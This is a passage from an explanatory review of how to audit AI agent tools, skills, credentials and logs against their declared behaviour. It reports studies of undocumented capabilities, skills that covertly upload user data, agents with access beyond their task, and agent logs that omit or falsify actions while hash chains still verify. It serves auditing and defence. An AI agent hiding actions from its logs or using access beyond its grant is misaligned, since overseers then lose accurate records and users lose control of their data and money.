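Popularity was a poor guide to accuracy. The share of full matches fell from 53.5% among servers with fewer than ten GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, to 29.1% among those with 1,000 to 9,999. None of the 19 servers with at least 10,000 stars had a severe mismatch, but at the overall rate, fewer than one would be expected in a group that small.

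Li and colleagues also found mismatches in individual projects. The documentation for longport-mcp, which connects agents to a trading service, leaves out the functions that submit and cancel orders. The documentation for zerops-mcp describes a read-only connection to GitHub, but the code includes a function that changes user information. mcpx-py, a kit for building MCP software, has an undocumented function that can shut down any process on the computer.

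It is less clear whether these functions are hidden from the agent. Li and colleagues took the declared features from documents that people read, which can differ from the tool list that the server sends to the model. If longport-mcp registers its order function as a tool, the model will see it on that list, but a person who reads only the README will not know about it. A function in the code may also be an internal helper that no agent can call directly.

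Li and colleagues report no comparison of MCPDiff's ratings with human judgments. Shi and colleagues had no runnable copy of MCPDiff, so they rebuilt it from the paper's description. Their version flagged 90 of the 197 inconsistent tools in their hand-labelled set. MCPDiff is designed to find undocumented features and ignore documented features that the code lacks, so it was bound to miss many overclaims. For example, it would not count the order tool's missing confirmation prompt as an inconsistency.

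### SkillConsist and agent skills

Descriptions are harder to compare with implementations for skills, because a skill's text can be part of its implementation. If a skill's instructions include "run the synchronization script and upload its result", the agent will do that, so the sentence is part of the implementation. An example command elsewhere in the same file may only show users what the skill supports, in which case it is a declaration.

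SkillConsist, a program from Meng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), uses a language model to separate a skill's declared behaviours from its implemented ones. For each behaviour, the model records the conditions, the file or other object affected, the effect and where the information appears in the skill. The program adds further records of implemented behaviour from code analysis and controlled test runs. It links related records because one sentence in a declaration can correspond to several steps in the code. It then checks whether each declared behaviour appears in the implementation and whether each implemented behaviour appears in the declaration.

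If the documentation gives JSON as the default export format and the code uses CSV, SkillConsist reports a conflict. But it reports a behaviour as missing only after searching everything that could contain it, and otherwise records the result as unknown. When Meng and colleagues removed the search requirement, false positives rose from 278 to 5,039. Silent omissions are hard to prove partly because failing to find a matching sentence or function is weak evidence that none exists.

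The team tested SkillConsist on 633 skills that human reviewers had labelled. Of these, 500 were the most downloaded skills on ClawHub, a public registry, and 133 came from a benchmark for attacks through skill files. The reviewers judged 319 skills inconsistent, including 259 of the 500 from ClawHub (52%). They found 442 inconsistencies: 218 declared behaviours that the skill did not implement, 183 conflicts and 41 undeclared behaviours.

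SkillConsist identified inconsistent skills with a precision of 86.85% and a recall of 89.03%. It was less successful at finding the exact inconsistency, with a precision of 67.60% and a recall of 58.14%. This makes it more useful for deciding which skills to review than for telling a developer what to fix. The two reviewers' independent labels also differed at times, with an agreement score of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

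### Which mismatches matter

In *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited another 575 skills and confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies. They counted conflicts between documents as well as between documents and code. For instance, one charting skill lists a software library as version 6 in one place and version 7.9.0 in another.

| Study | What it compares | Share inconsistent | Who decides |
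|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Tool entries and code | 11.2% of described tools, 35% of servers | Language model, with 400 tools checked by hand |
| Li and colleagues | README and similar files, and code | About 13% of servers | Automatic comparison |
| Meng and colleagues | A skill's declarations and its implementation | 52% of 500 popular skills | Human reviewers |
| Fan and colleagues | A skill's documents, code and requirements | 67.4% of 488 skills from GitHub | Automatic audit, then human reviewers |

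A skill contains more text than a tool entry, and a single error makes the whole skill inconsistent, so the differences between these figures do not show that skills are several times less accurate than tools. Shi and colleagues' figure also rises from 11.2% to 35% when they count servers instead of tools.

The studies also disagree about which errors to count. Fan and colleagues leave out undocumented capabilities by default because they consider them typically benign, whereas Li and colleagues count only those. Each choice suits the team's question. Fan and colleagues wanted to measure task failure, which a missing feature can cause, while an undocumented feature may do something the user never approved. But neither choice is safe as a general rule. Counting only undocumented capabilities would miss the order tool's missing prompt, an overclaim that could cost money. Leaving them out would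 miss a skill that Meng and colleagues describe, which offers to synchronise email but also forwards local email files to an outside address.

Fan and colleagues tested how often mismatches cause failures by running three models on 49 tasks, each built around one real inconsistency, with both the original skill and a corrected one. The models read the skill in 97% of runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed because of the inconsistency in 30% of runs, Qwen3.6-35B in 24% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 12%. DeepSeek often ran into the same problem but recovered, so the number of mismatches in a skill is a poor guide to how often it will fail. The tests measured whether agents completed their tasks, but a secret upload can do harm even when the agent completes its task.

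### What reading the code cannot settle

All these methods need the code. A company that runs an MCP server on its own machines can publish the tool entries and keep everything else private, leaving an outside reviewer with only the description. Even if the company publishes its code, the reviewer has to trust that the server runs that version. The measured rates don't show how accurate descriptions are on closed servers. Shi and colleagues' results also cover only servers written in Python, which make up nearly 40% of working MCP servers.

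The effect of code can depend on things outside it. The invoice agent's draft_payment tool sends a request to the finance system, and a setting there might determine whether the request creates a draft or an actual payment. The same code could therefore match its description at one company but not at another. Similarly, the PDF converter's code shows that it uploads the file, but not whether the outside service keeps a copy.

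Some behaviour is also hard to find even when it is in the code. A program can choose which function to call as it runs, for example by reading a name from a configuration file. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) reports that its code analysis misses such calls. For JavaScript and shell scripts, the analysis also misses data passed between files, so a skill that reads a password in one file and sends it out from another could escape detection. The study excludes behaviour that begins after installation and leaves no trace in the original package.

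Comparing a tool's description with its code covers only the version checked. The developer may later change either one without updating the other. *MCP Registry Description Drift* (2026), a blog post about an 89-day study of such changes, advises users to keep each installed server at a fixed version and to check a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of a tool's entry whenever an agent calls it. The hash changes if the description does, but not if the operator of a remote server changes only the code.

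## Credentials and permissions that are understated

A tool's code shows which requests the tool can send, but the credential determines which of those requests the other system accepts. In the invoice agent's BOM, the declarer replaced "unknown" with "payment drafts only", although the token gives access to the whole finance system. Reading the agent's code would not reveal this error, because the finance system stores the token's permissions.

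### What a full account of a credential contains

A reviewer needs to know five things about a credential, and "payment drafts only" answers only one of them, wrongly. A true entry for the invoice agent might contain these invented details:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | A service account that two other finance programs also use |
| Operations and resources | Read and change everything in the finance system, including payroll |
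| Lifetime | No expiry date |
| Revocation | Only the finance system's administrator, and the two other programs would stop as well |
| Onward use | Any script or sub-agent that the agent starts can read the token |

An agent can act under its own identity or on behalf of its user. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) describes a web application whose public code contained a secret that let any visitor log in as the application. Its owners had given the application its own permissions, although permissions tied to the signed-in user would have been enough. Permissions tied to a user normally give access only to what that user may see. An invoice agent with its own permissions could show a junior clerk records that the clerk cannot open.

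Many organisations give all their employees the same token, according to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025). Every action then appears in the logs under the same identity, and replacing the token means updating every employee's configuration. The paper also notes that Snowflake's official MCP server has a tool that accepts any database query. A declaration could list that tool correctly without specifying which data the agent can reach.

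The lifetime of a credential often depends on the service behind it. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that OAuth, a standard for delegating access, can supply short-lived, limited-scope tokens. Services that don't support OAuth require API keys, which usually stay valid for a long time. Some developers write these keys into published code. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) found usable keys for language model services in MCP servers, and anyone who read the code could run up charges on them.

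Credentials can also leak while the agent works. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identified 520 skills with 1,708 security issues and traced 73.5% of the vulnerabilities to debug logging. Agent software passes a script's printed output to the model, so a token that a developer prints to check the script also enters the model's context.

Two skills can together leak a credential even if neither does so alone. In *Scan Before You Install*, Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026) give the example of a backup skill that copies login keys to a shared folder and a debugging skill that uploads recent files from that folder. Their scan of 1,587 public skills found only two harmful combinations, one of which disclosed a token.

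### Declared and effective scope

The declared scope is the access that a declaration lists. The effective scope is everything the agent can do with the credentials within its reach. In symbols, D is the declared scope, S₁ to Sₙ are the scopes of all credentials the agent can use, and B is the set of actions that the sandbox and network settings permit:

E = (S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ) ∩ B

The declaration understates the agent's access if the effective scope E contains anything outside the declared scope D. A developer may understate it by considering only the credential they supplied, or only its intended use.

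The invoice agent could get its extra access in three ways. One is an inherited role. Suppose its service account belongs to the "accounts payable" group, and an administrator later gives that group access to payroll. The agent can now read salaries, although nobody has changed its code, its token or its BOM.

A declaration can also understate an agent's permissions when its token is broader than its job. If the finance system offers only "read" and "full access" tokens, a developer whose agent has to write drafts must choose full access. "Payment drafts only" then describes the developer's intention rather than the token's permissions. The agent's tools may limit it to drafts for a while, but a new tool, a script or a thief who copies the token can use its full access.

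The third is access the session already has. If the agent runs on an accountant's computer, a script it starts may be able to read the accountant's files and the keys stored in environment variables. The taxonomy *MCP-38* (2026) includes a scenario in which a compromised server gets the agent to call a tool that prints all environment variables, including keys for a cloud account and a database. The invoice agent's developer never issued those keys and would have no reason to list them.

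### Credentials in MCP servers

An MCP server can involve two sets of credentials: those the client shows to the server, and those the server uses to reach the service behind it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, examined how 7,973 live servers check their clients:

| What the server requires | Servers | Share |
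|---|---|---|
| No credential | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the open servers the team sampled looked like tests or demonstrations, but one let anyone who connected query over 5,000 internal customer records, with names, phone numbers and addresses. An agent needs no credential to use such a server, so an agent BOM could accurately list no credentials even though the agent could read every record.

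The team then tested 119 of the OAuth servers in detail. Of these, 81 (68%) also obtained access to another service on the user's behalf. For example, a server for the note-taking service Notion checks the agent's token and then uses a second token to call Notion. An entry that listed only the first token would omit the access that matters most to the user. Zhou and colleagues found at least one flaw in the login process of every server they tested, and many of the flaws could let an attacker take over an account. The team had to exclude servers behind strict company controls and those that require manual registration, so the 119 were not a random sample.

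Other counts give OAuth a smaller share. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 380 of 414 internet-facing servers lacked OAuth, and that some static tokens were predictable or empty. Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, analysed more than 5,200 open-source servers for Astrix, a company that sells protection for such credentials, and found that 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on long-lived static secrets and 8.5% used OAuth. The gap between 8% and 30% is unsurprising because the studies cover different populations. Their figures also concern the type of credential more than its scope. A reviewer cannot tell from the type what the agent can reach, because a static key can be narrow and an OAuth token broad.

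### A permission field that removes prompts

The "allowed-tools" entry in a skill's header pre-approves tools but does not restrict them. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the approval lasts for the turn that invokes the skill. Tools missing from the list remain available under the usual rules. A skill that lists only file reading can therefore still contain an instruction to run a shell command, and the user will see a prompt unless an earlier choice or setting already allows the command.

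Claude Code has a separate entry, "disallowed-tools", that does remove tools, but only until the user's next message. The program ignores a misspelled entry without reporting an error, so an author who mistypes "disallowed-tools" may wrongly believe that the skill cannot use the shell.

The same skill header can have different effects in different software. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), Claude Code applies the header's allowed-tools entry, but Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, does not read it. Under the SDK, the skill runs with whatever tools the host application grants.

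The entry lists only tools, so an author cannot use it to declare that a script reads an API key from an environment variable. An author could mention this in the header's free-text compatibility entry, but a program would have nothing precise to compare with the code. Four proposals in the format's repository would add entries for credentials, environment access, capabilities or required permissions. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a permission manifest that would also cover secrets and delegation.

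Even a correct entry may be too general to be useful. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) documents a library of 163 skills. Of these, 100 list tools in the allowed-tools entry, and 94 of those include a shell. A shell can run almost any program, including one that reads credentials or uploads files. According to the paper, the other 63 skills may need tools even though they declare none.

### What 6,309 skills declare

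In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared declarations with capabilities for 6,309 skill listings on two marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub. A language model read every file in each skill and labelled the capabilities it found evidence for. The team also ran all but three of the skills in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and recorded their processes, tool calls and network activity.

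| Capability found in the files | Share of listings |
|---|---|
| Run shell commands | About 50% |
| Read files | 35% |
| Write files | 31% |
| Send data over the network | 31% |
| Access credentials | 13% |

Installing a skill lets its author direct the privileges that the agent's session already has, including its credentials, but adds no new ones. In 397 listings, the model found both credential access and network access, a combination that could let a skill send a key off the computer. Only 5.4% of listings received a malicious or suspicious verdict.

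Of the 6,061 listings with a readable header, 770 (12.7%) declared any tools. For these, Pandey and colleagues compared the declared tools with the evidence for five types of capability. They left out credential and environment access because skill authors had no way to declare either, so every skill that used them would have looked understated.

| Declared tools compared with the files | Listings | Share of 770 |
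|---|---|---|
| Some capabilities missing, none extra | 300 | 39% |
| Some missing and some extra | 157 | 20% |
| Some extra, none missing | 147 | 19% |
| Match | 166 | 22% |

Of the declarations, 457 (59%) understated what the skill could do and 304 (39%) overstated it. Skill authors mostly left out shell and network access and overstated file reading. Pandey and colleagues suggest that authors tend to request too many permissions they can name concretely and overlook broader abilities, such as making an outbound connection.

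A list that omits the shell misleads a reviewer who treats it as an inventory, but the agent's usual prompts stay in place. Listing an unnecessary tool removes a prompt, so only overstatement changes what the agent may do without asking. An author who wants the user to approve each shell command should leave the shell off the list. The 59% therefore shows how poorly the list works as an inventory, which the format never required it to be, and is weak evidence that authors were careless or dishonest.

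The two marketplaces differed sharply:

| Marketplace | Readable headers | Declared any tools | Share of those that understated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | 2,196 | 388 (17.7%) | 88% |
| skillsmp | 3,865 | 382 (9.9%) | 31% |

ClawHub accounted for half of the declarations but about three-quarters of the understated ones, so the overall figure of 59% would change considerably with a different mix of marketplaces. Reviewers cannot treat a declaration as a sign that its author was careful, because authors on ClawHub declared more often but less accurately.

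### Evidence from files and from sandbox runs

The sandbox runs showed much less activity than the files suggested. About half the listings had evidence of shell access, but the team recorded shell commands for only 518 listings, or one in twelve. They recorded credential reads for 344 and outbound requests for 286. One run follows only a few of the paths through a skill, so the skill may have capabilities that did not appear.

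Some of the recorded activity may also have come from the agent that ran the skills. The team made control runs for a smaller group of listings, and every control run included shell commands and environment reads. Most listings had no control run, so Pandey and colleagues treat an observed action as occurring alongside a skill and do not attribute it to the skill.

In the sandbox, 91 of the 770 listings with declarations used at least one of the five types of capability, and 54 of those 91 used a type they had not declared. This fits the finding that authors tend to leave things out, but the sample is small, and the agent itself may have caused some of the undeclared actions.

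The two methods also produced different risk findings. Pandey and colleagues counted 3,339 listings in which at least one method found a risk, but both methods flagged only 978 of them. Another 1,653 were flagged only by reading the files, and 708 only by the sandbox. Reading found unvetted outside components in 703 listings, compared with one in the sandbox. The sandbox found effects spreading beyond the skill in 730 listings, compared with 526 for reading. The team also found skills with a setup script that makes lasting changes to the agent's configuration, although no file in the skill refers to the script. An ordinary run never starts the script, so it can only be found by reading the files.

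### How reliable the 59% is

Pandey and colleagues chose listings by popularity band and excluded the most popular skills and those that hardly anyone uses. One publisher accounts for 266 listings. The percentages therefore may not hold for either marketplace as a whole.

The capability labels are a bigger uncertainty. If the model mistook an example command for an instruction, it would wrongly record shell access for the skill and make a correct declaration look understated. A real omission would go undetected if the model missed the undeclared capability. The team had no external set of correct labels to check against. Reviewers read 140 apparently harmless listings in full and found no missed threats, but they were checking for malicious intent, not the accuracy of the capability labels.

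Metano Labs, where three of the five authors work, built and operates the scanner, an interest the paper discloses. Metano Labs has not released its rubric, prompts or the scanned skills, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison. The count of 770 declarations is much more reliable than the 59% figure, because anyone can read a header without judging what the rest of the skill can do.

### Why app developers asked for too much

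Pandey and colleagues contrast their result with earlier research on Android apps, browser extensions and Alexa voice skills, where the typical developer asked for more permissions than the software needed. They attribute the difference to enforcement. Android blocks an app from using a permission its developer did not request. A developer who forgets to request camera access will probably notice during testing, when the camera fails. An unnecessary request causes no failure, so it can easily remain in the released app.

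The allowed-tools entry creates no such pressure. A skill that doesn't list the shell can still use it, with at most an extra prompt, so its author may never notice the omission. On this account, a declaration is more useful as an upper limit when the system enforces it. An Android app's list may include permissions the app never uses, but a reviewer can rely on it to cover what the system lets the app do.

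The explanation is plausible, but it compares two somewhat different kinds of request. Android developers request access, while skill authors request freedom from prompts, and they may have good reasons to request little of it. The reversal also may not hold on skillsmp, where only 31% of declarations understated the skill.

### Access that exceeds the task

A correct declaration can describe far too much access. If the invoice agent's BOM stated that its token opens payroll, the entry would be true, and the agent would still have no need for payroll. These invented cases separate the two questions:

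| | Access is declared | Access is not declared |
|---|---|---|
| Task needs it | The user asks for a draft, and the BOM lists drafting | The user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the BOM omits the payment tool |
| Task does not need it | The BOM lists payroll access for an agent that only drafts payments | The user asks for a summary, and an unlisted script uploads the invoices |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, study whether an action exceeds the user's task. For an action a and a user's request p, their definition amounts to this:

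OverPriv(a, p) = sensitive(a) and (not authorised(a, p) or unnecessary(a, p))

Sensitive actions include reading private data, sending data out, running commands and making lasting changes. An action is unnecessary if the agent can still complete the task without it. Uploading a report can therefore be acceptable when the user asks the agent to share it, but excessive when the user asks the agent only to read it.

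One skill in the study, "deep-work", tracks and charts periods of concentrated work. When a user asks for a report on the last seven days, the skill also tells the agent to send the report to an outside recipient on Telegram and to collect network settings and command history to send. The upload falls outside the skill's stated purpose of local tracking, and the user's request does not require it.

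The SkillScope program maps a skill's instructions and code as a graph of actions and selects the actions that may go beyond the skill's stated purpose. A language model writes user requests that should trigger each selected action. SkillScope runs the skill once as written and once with the action removed or disabled. A model judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the second run still achieved the user's goal.

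Wu and colleagues applied this to 68,312 skills and confirmed excessive actions in 6,590 (9.6%). Instructions caused the problem in 5,541 of these skills and code in 1,498, including 449 where both did. About 55% of the 6,590 skills ran unnecessary operations, and the other 45% collected or sent too much data. The program also confirmed excessive actions for 7,033 of 16,743 test requests, but it wrote those requests to trigger suspect actions, so everyday users would probably trigger fewer.

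The team's two checks of SkillScope's accuracy are hard to reconcile. In a test on 200 labelled skills, SkillScope correctly flagged 95 of the 100 with excessive actions and wrongly flagged six of the 100 without. At those rates, roughly 3,900 of the 6,590 flags in the whole collection would be wrong. But when the team examined 300 of the flagged skills by hand, the weighted share of correct flags was 94%. The results may differ because the harmless skills in the test were harder to judge than typical ones. The manual check is the better guide to how many of the 6,590 flags are correct, but it doesn't measure how many skills with excessive actions SkillScope missed.

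A program that judges a skill's access against its stated purpose also depends on how the skill's author words that purpose. *SkillPrivus* (Fernandez-Espinosa, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) looks for skills that work and aren't malicious but use personal data in ways their purpose or context doesn't justify. One skill is described as letting users talk to their Apple Health data, but it sends health questions to an outside service that the description doesn't identify. The audit flagged 307 of 563 skills that handle personal data. Its judgments matched those of human annotators in 83.2% of cases, but agreement corrected for chance was only 0.35.

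Fernandez-Espinosa and colleagues recognise that a skill's author could make almost any use of data look justified by writing a broad enough description. Therefore, even if the description mentions the transfer, their audit requires credentials and highly sensitive data, such as health records, to stay on the user's computer unless the skill explicitly requires the user's consent.

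## Logging and approval claims

A complete log would expose the other two errors in the invoice agent's BOM, because it would contain calls to the unlisted payment tool and requests for records that a drafting token could not open. But the BOM's entry for logs, "all tool calls", is also false. A reviewer who trusts that entry will see no payments in the log and conclude that the agent made none.

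A false entry about logging can do more harm than admitting that there is no log. If the BOM stated "logs: none", somebody investigating missing money would go straight to the finance system's ledger. If it falsely stated "logs: all tool calls", they would probably search the agent's log, find no payment and turn to other suspects. Approval records have the same weakness if the agent's own software keeps them, because the software that failed to get an approval also produces the log that should show it is missing.

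### Four properties of a log

A claim that an agent logs all its tool calls combines four properties, and each needs its own test:

| Property | How it could fail for the invoice agent | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Logging is on | A software update turns the log off | Make a harmless call and look for an entry |
| Entries are intact | Someone deletes a line after a complaint | Compare the log with a copy or hash that another party holds |
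| Entries are accurate | The log shows €480 for a payment of €4,800 | Look up the entry in the bank's records |
| Every relevant action has an entry | Payment calls bypass the logging code | Start from the bank's records and look for each payment in the log |

The last two tests need different starting points. An auditor can start from the log to find incorrect entries, but needs a list of actions from another source to find any that were not logged.

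A log can have the first three properties and still be incomplete. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) describes an example in SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents. A harness is the program that carries out a model's tool calls, and it usually also writes the log. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends three, the harness refuses the reply and asks for a single call, but its log contains neither the reply nor the refusal. SWE-agent dropped replies, for this or one other reason, in 19 of 28 runs with the model GPT-5.5. The refused calls never ran, so the log still covers what the agent did. But an investigator checking whether the agent had attempted something forbidden could miss the attempt.

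Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered logs from five harnesses with a second record kept outside the harness, and judged that 33 of the logs, nearly all from SWE-agent, would mislead a reader. Someone with only the logs could not tell these 33 from the rest.

### What a signed chain protects

Operators often offer tamper-evident logs as an answer to doubts about their records. The usual method is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

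hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of text. If someone later changes the second entry, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. The operator can also sign the latest hash with a private key so others can check who sealed the log.

Suppose the invoice agent reads an invoice, drafts a payment and sends it, but the logging code does not record the last step. The log contains e₁ and e₂, with hashes h₁ and h₂. An auditor recalculates both hashes and finds that they match and that the signature is valid. But the log would have the same entries, hashes and signature if the agent had stopped after the draft, so the auditor cannot determine from the log whether the agent sent the payment.

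A hash chain does not fully protect the entries it contains. Whoever holds the signing key can delete an entry, recalculate the later hashes and sign the new version. To make such changes detectable, an outside party has to keep a checkpoint, which is a copy of an earlier hash. The checkpoint exposes changes to entries logged before it was made, but it does not reveal a payment that was never logged.

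Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the log of a coding harness called aider, then made the harness write false logs. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model never produced in another 14. The hash chain still verified in all 28 runs. They also had a language model inspect the source code of 16 agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. The model found none. Three frameworks kept an append-only log, but they wrote it themselves, and the other 13 kept nothing comparable. A model from a second company reached the same result for 15 of the frameworks and rated the other as partly meeting the standard.

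Reading the log more carefully does not solve the problem either. Dai and colleagues made one careful change to each of 115 logs and asked readers whether each log had been altered:

| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Unaltered logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

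Gemini caught more alterations than the other models mainly because it doubted logs whether or not they had been altered. The models understood the logs well enough to correctly name, from the log alone, the fault the coding agent was dealing with in 74% to 91% of runs, but they had nothing to compare the log with. Omissions were especially hard to spot. When the team asked directly whether a log was faithful, Claude doubted 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply and 5 of 13 unaltered ones.

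### Fixing a claim before checking it

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, borrow a method from professional auditing, where the auditor confirms before starting that there are suitable criteria and that the necessary evidence is obtainable. They call a claim about an agent auditable when four things are fixed in advance:

- the policy the agent must follow, and its version
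- the actions and the period the claim covers
- the records needed to check it, each obtainable from a named writer
- the rule for reaching a verdict

The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this test regardless of what the logs show. The claim "A person approves every external email" is more specific, but it also doesn't specify a policy version or a period, or mention records.

The rule allows three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one action in scope broke the policy. If the breach is an omission, such as a missing approval, the record that should contain the missing item must be complete for the relevant period. The claim is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope and that each action complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record so that the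 reader knows what to ask for.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the method with a firm whose agent summarises documents in one client folder and emails them. They constructed the records for teaching and did not run an agent. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". The auditable version of this claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an outside address in March 2026 met policy P-7, version 3.

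P-7 requires a grant, a permission issued by the firm's authorization server. The grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email goes out. The new claim is narrower than the old one because it doesn't cover emails without attachments and it allows a person to approve several documents for one recipient at once.

Three records are relevant to the claim: the log the agent writes, the authorization server's record of grants, and the mail gateway's record of deliveries. Every external email must pass through the gateway. Other teams in the firm run the server and the gateway.

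### One claim in five states of evidence

| State | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | The March claim is undecidable |
| B | For one email, all three logs agree on recipient and attachment | This email complied |
| C | For a second email, a confirmation in the agent's chat window and a delivery, but no grant in a complete grant log | The March claim is contradicted |
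| D | For a third email, no grant reference, and the grant log for that hour is lost | This email is undecidable |
| E | The signed agent log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway shows four | The fourth email is undecidable |

In State A, the auditor has only a declaration. It shows that the agent is allowed to email any domain, although its task involves one outside lawyer. It also shows that somebody configured an approval step, but it contains no emails, so the auditor cannot tell from it whether that step worked in March.

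State B shows a compliant email. The server recorded the approval three seconds before the agent's log recorded the email and four seconds before the gateway delivered it. The gateway also calculated the attachment's hash itself. The March claim still needs the same evidence for every other delivery.

The email in State C went to a press address. A user's account confirmed it in the agent's chat window, and the user may well have meant to send it. But P-7 requires a grant, and a confirmation recorded by the agent's own interface does not count as a grant. Zhao and colleagues cite a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, stating that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". If the grant log is complete, this one email contradicts the claim for the whole month.

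That proviso applies to State D, where a storage migration destroyed an hour of the grant log. The auditor cannot find a grant for the third email, but it may have been in the lost hour, so the auditor should not report a breach of P-7. The auditor should report the lost log as a separate failure.

In State E, the agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that its log does not cover, or the log may have dropped the entry. Alternatively, a person may have sent the email from the same account. The valid signature does not help distinguish between these explanations.

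States C and E together show that an operator can receive a milder verdict by keeping a worse log. The gateway in the example records a shared account, so the auditor knows that the agent sent the press email only because the agent's own log includes it. If the agent had left that email out, the verdict would have been "undecidable" instead of "contradicted". Zhao and colleagues recommend that the gateway record which program sent each email, which would let the auditor identify the agent's emails without relying on the agent's log. Until it does, a buyer has good reason to treat "undecidable" as a failure to prove the claim, even when the cause is innocent.

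### Three conditions for support

Zhao and colleagues also prove that certain kinds of evidence can never support such a claim. Their proofs rest on these assumptions:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out actions but never invents them.
- An independent writer accurately records whatever passes through its system, and the audited party cannot change or forge those records.
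- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it.

A decision rule is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one. If two possible histories leave identical records, any rule must give the same verdict for both. If the claim is true in one and false in the other, the only sound verdict is "undecidable".

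Suppose an auditor reads only the agent's log, which lists emails a and b, both with valid grants. The agent may have sent only these two, or it may also have sent email c without a grant and left it out of the log. The log is the same in both cases, so no sound rule can return "supported" for the claim that every email had a valid grant. More generally, a claim that no forbidden action took place is supported only if independent evidence would have revealed such an action, for example the log of a gateway that every email must pass through.

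An independent record of an approval must link it to the action's arguments, which are the values that determine the action's effect. For the invoice agent, these would include the payee, the account number and the amount. Suppose the authorization server recorded that a user approved an email at 10:02, but not its recipient or attachment. The records would be the same whether the agent sent the approved email or changed the recipient after approval. The draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force sets out seven minimum fields for audit records, but they do not include such arguments. A log that met only this minimum could not support a claim that a person approved each recipient.

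*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a gateway that would check an agent's structured statement of its intended action against facts that the server holds before the agent acts. If a person approves a draft, the gateway must check the current arguments and policy again before carrying it out. The gateway gave the specified result in all 136 scenarios that Zhu and Wang wrote, but they have not yet tested the step from approval to action. The gateway also has no effect on actions that bypass it.

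The last condition is that auditors check completeness separately from integrity. Suppose the operator adds signatures, a hash chain and an outside checkpoint to the agent's log. Every check succeeds both in the history where the agent never submitted an entry for the hidden email c and in the history where c never existed, so these additions don't help auditors tell the two apart.

Some of the assumptions do not always hold. A harness can invent log entries, as the aider test showed. Allowing for invented entries only adds possible histories, so the three impossibility results still hold. Some contradictions would be weaker, because an auditor could no longer treat the agent's own entry as proof that it took an action, though an operator has little reason to invent a breach. The assumption about accounts matters more in practice. If the invoice agent runs in an accountant's signed-in session,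 it may be able to approve its own request, and the server would record the accountant's name.

The three conditions are necessary but may not be sufficient. A mail gateway does not record documents that the agent uploads to a file-sharing site, and no record shows what an approver understood when giving approval. Zhao and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real audits.

### Matching two logs in both directions

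Suppose the invoice agent's developer has repaired its log to include payments, and that payments should pass through a bank gateway run by another company. These entries are invented:

| Payment | Agent's log | Gateway's log |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | €1,200 to Alder | €1,200 to Alder |
| 102 | €480 to Birch | €4,800 to Birch |
| 103 | €950 to Cedar | No entry |
| 104 | No entry | €700 to Dale |

Each log has three entries, so an auditor who only compared the totals would notice nothing.

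The auditor checks the agent's log against the gateway's and finds no match for payment 103. The payment may have failed after the agent logged it, the agent's software may have generated a false entry, or the money may have gone by another route. Asking Cedar whether it received €950 would help settle this.

The auditor then checks the payments against the agent's log and finds that payment 104 is missing from the log. Either the agent made the payment without logging it, or one of the other two programs that share its service account did. As in State E, the auditor needs a record of which program sent the request.

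Payment 102 is in both logs, but with different amounts. The agent's log may be wrong, or something between the agent and the gateway may have changed the amount. An auditor who matched payment numbers without comparing the arguments would miss the difference.

If A is the set of payments in the agent's log, G the set in the gateway's log and T the set of all payments the agent made, then matching can reveal differences between A and G. It cannot reveal this set:

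T − (A ∪ G)

A company card payment that the agent did not log would fall into it. Both logs can also contain the same false information, such as a wrong account number if a fraudster changed it on the invoice. The gateway does not record when the agent only reads payroll records, so if the agent left those reads out of its own log, neither log would show them.

Dai and colleagues measured how well two-way matching works for coding agents. They recorded all traffic between the harness and the model, every process the harness started, and every file it changed. A program then compared this outside record with the harness's log, piece by piece. In the strictest test, for which the team fixed the matching rules before the runs, the program found 64 of 66 alterations. On 84 unaltered logs, it raised no false alarms about invented or changed entries, and it correctly flagged 15 logs for omitting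 replies that SWE-agent had dropped.

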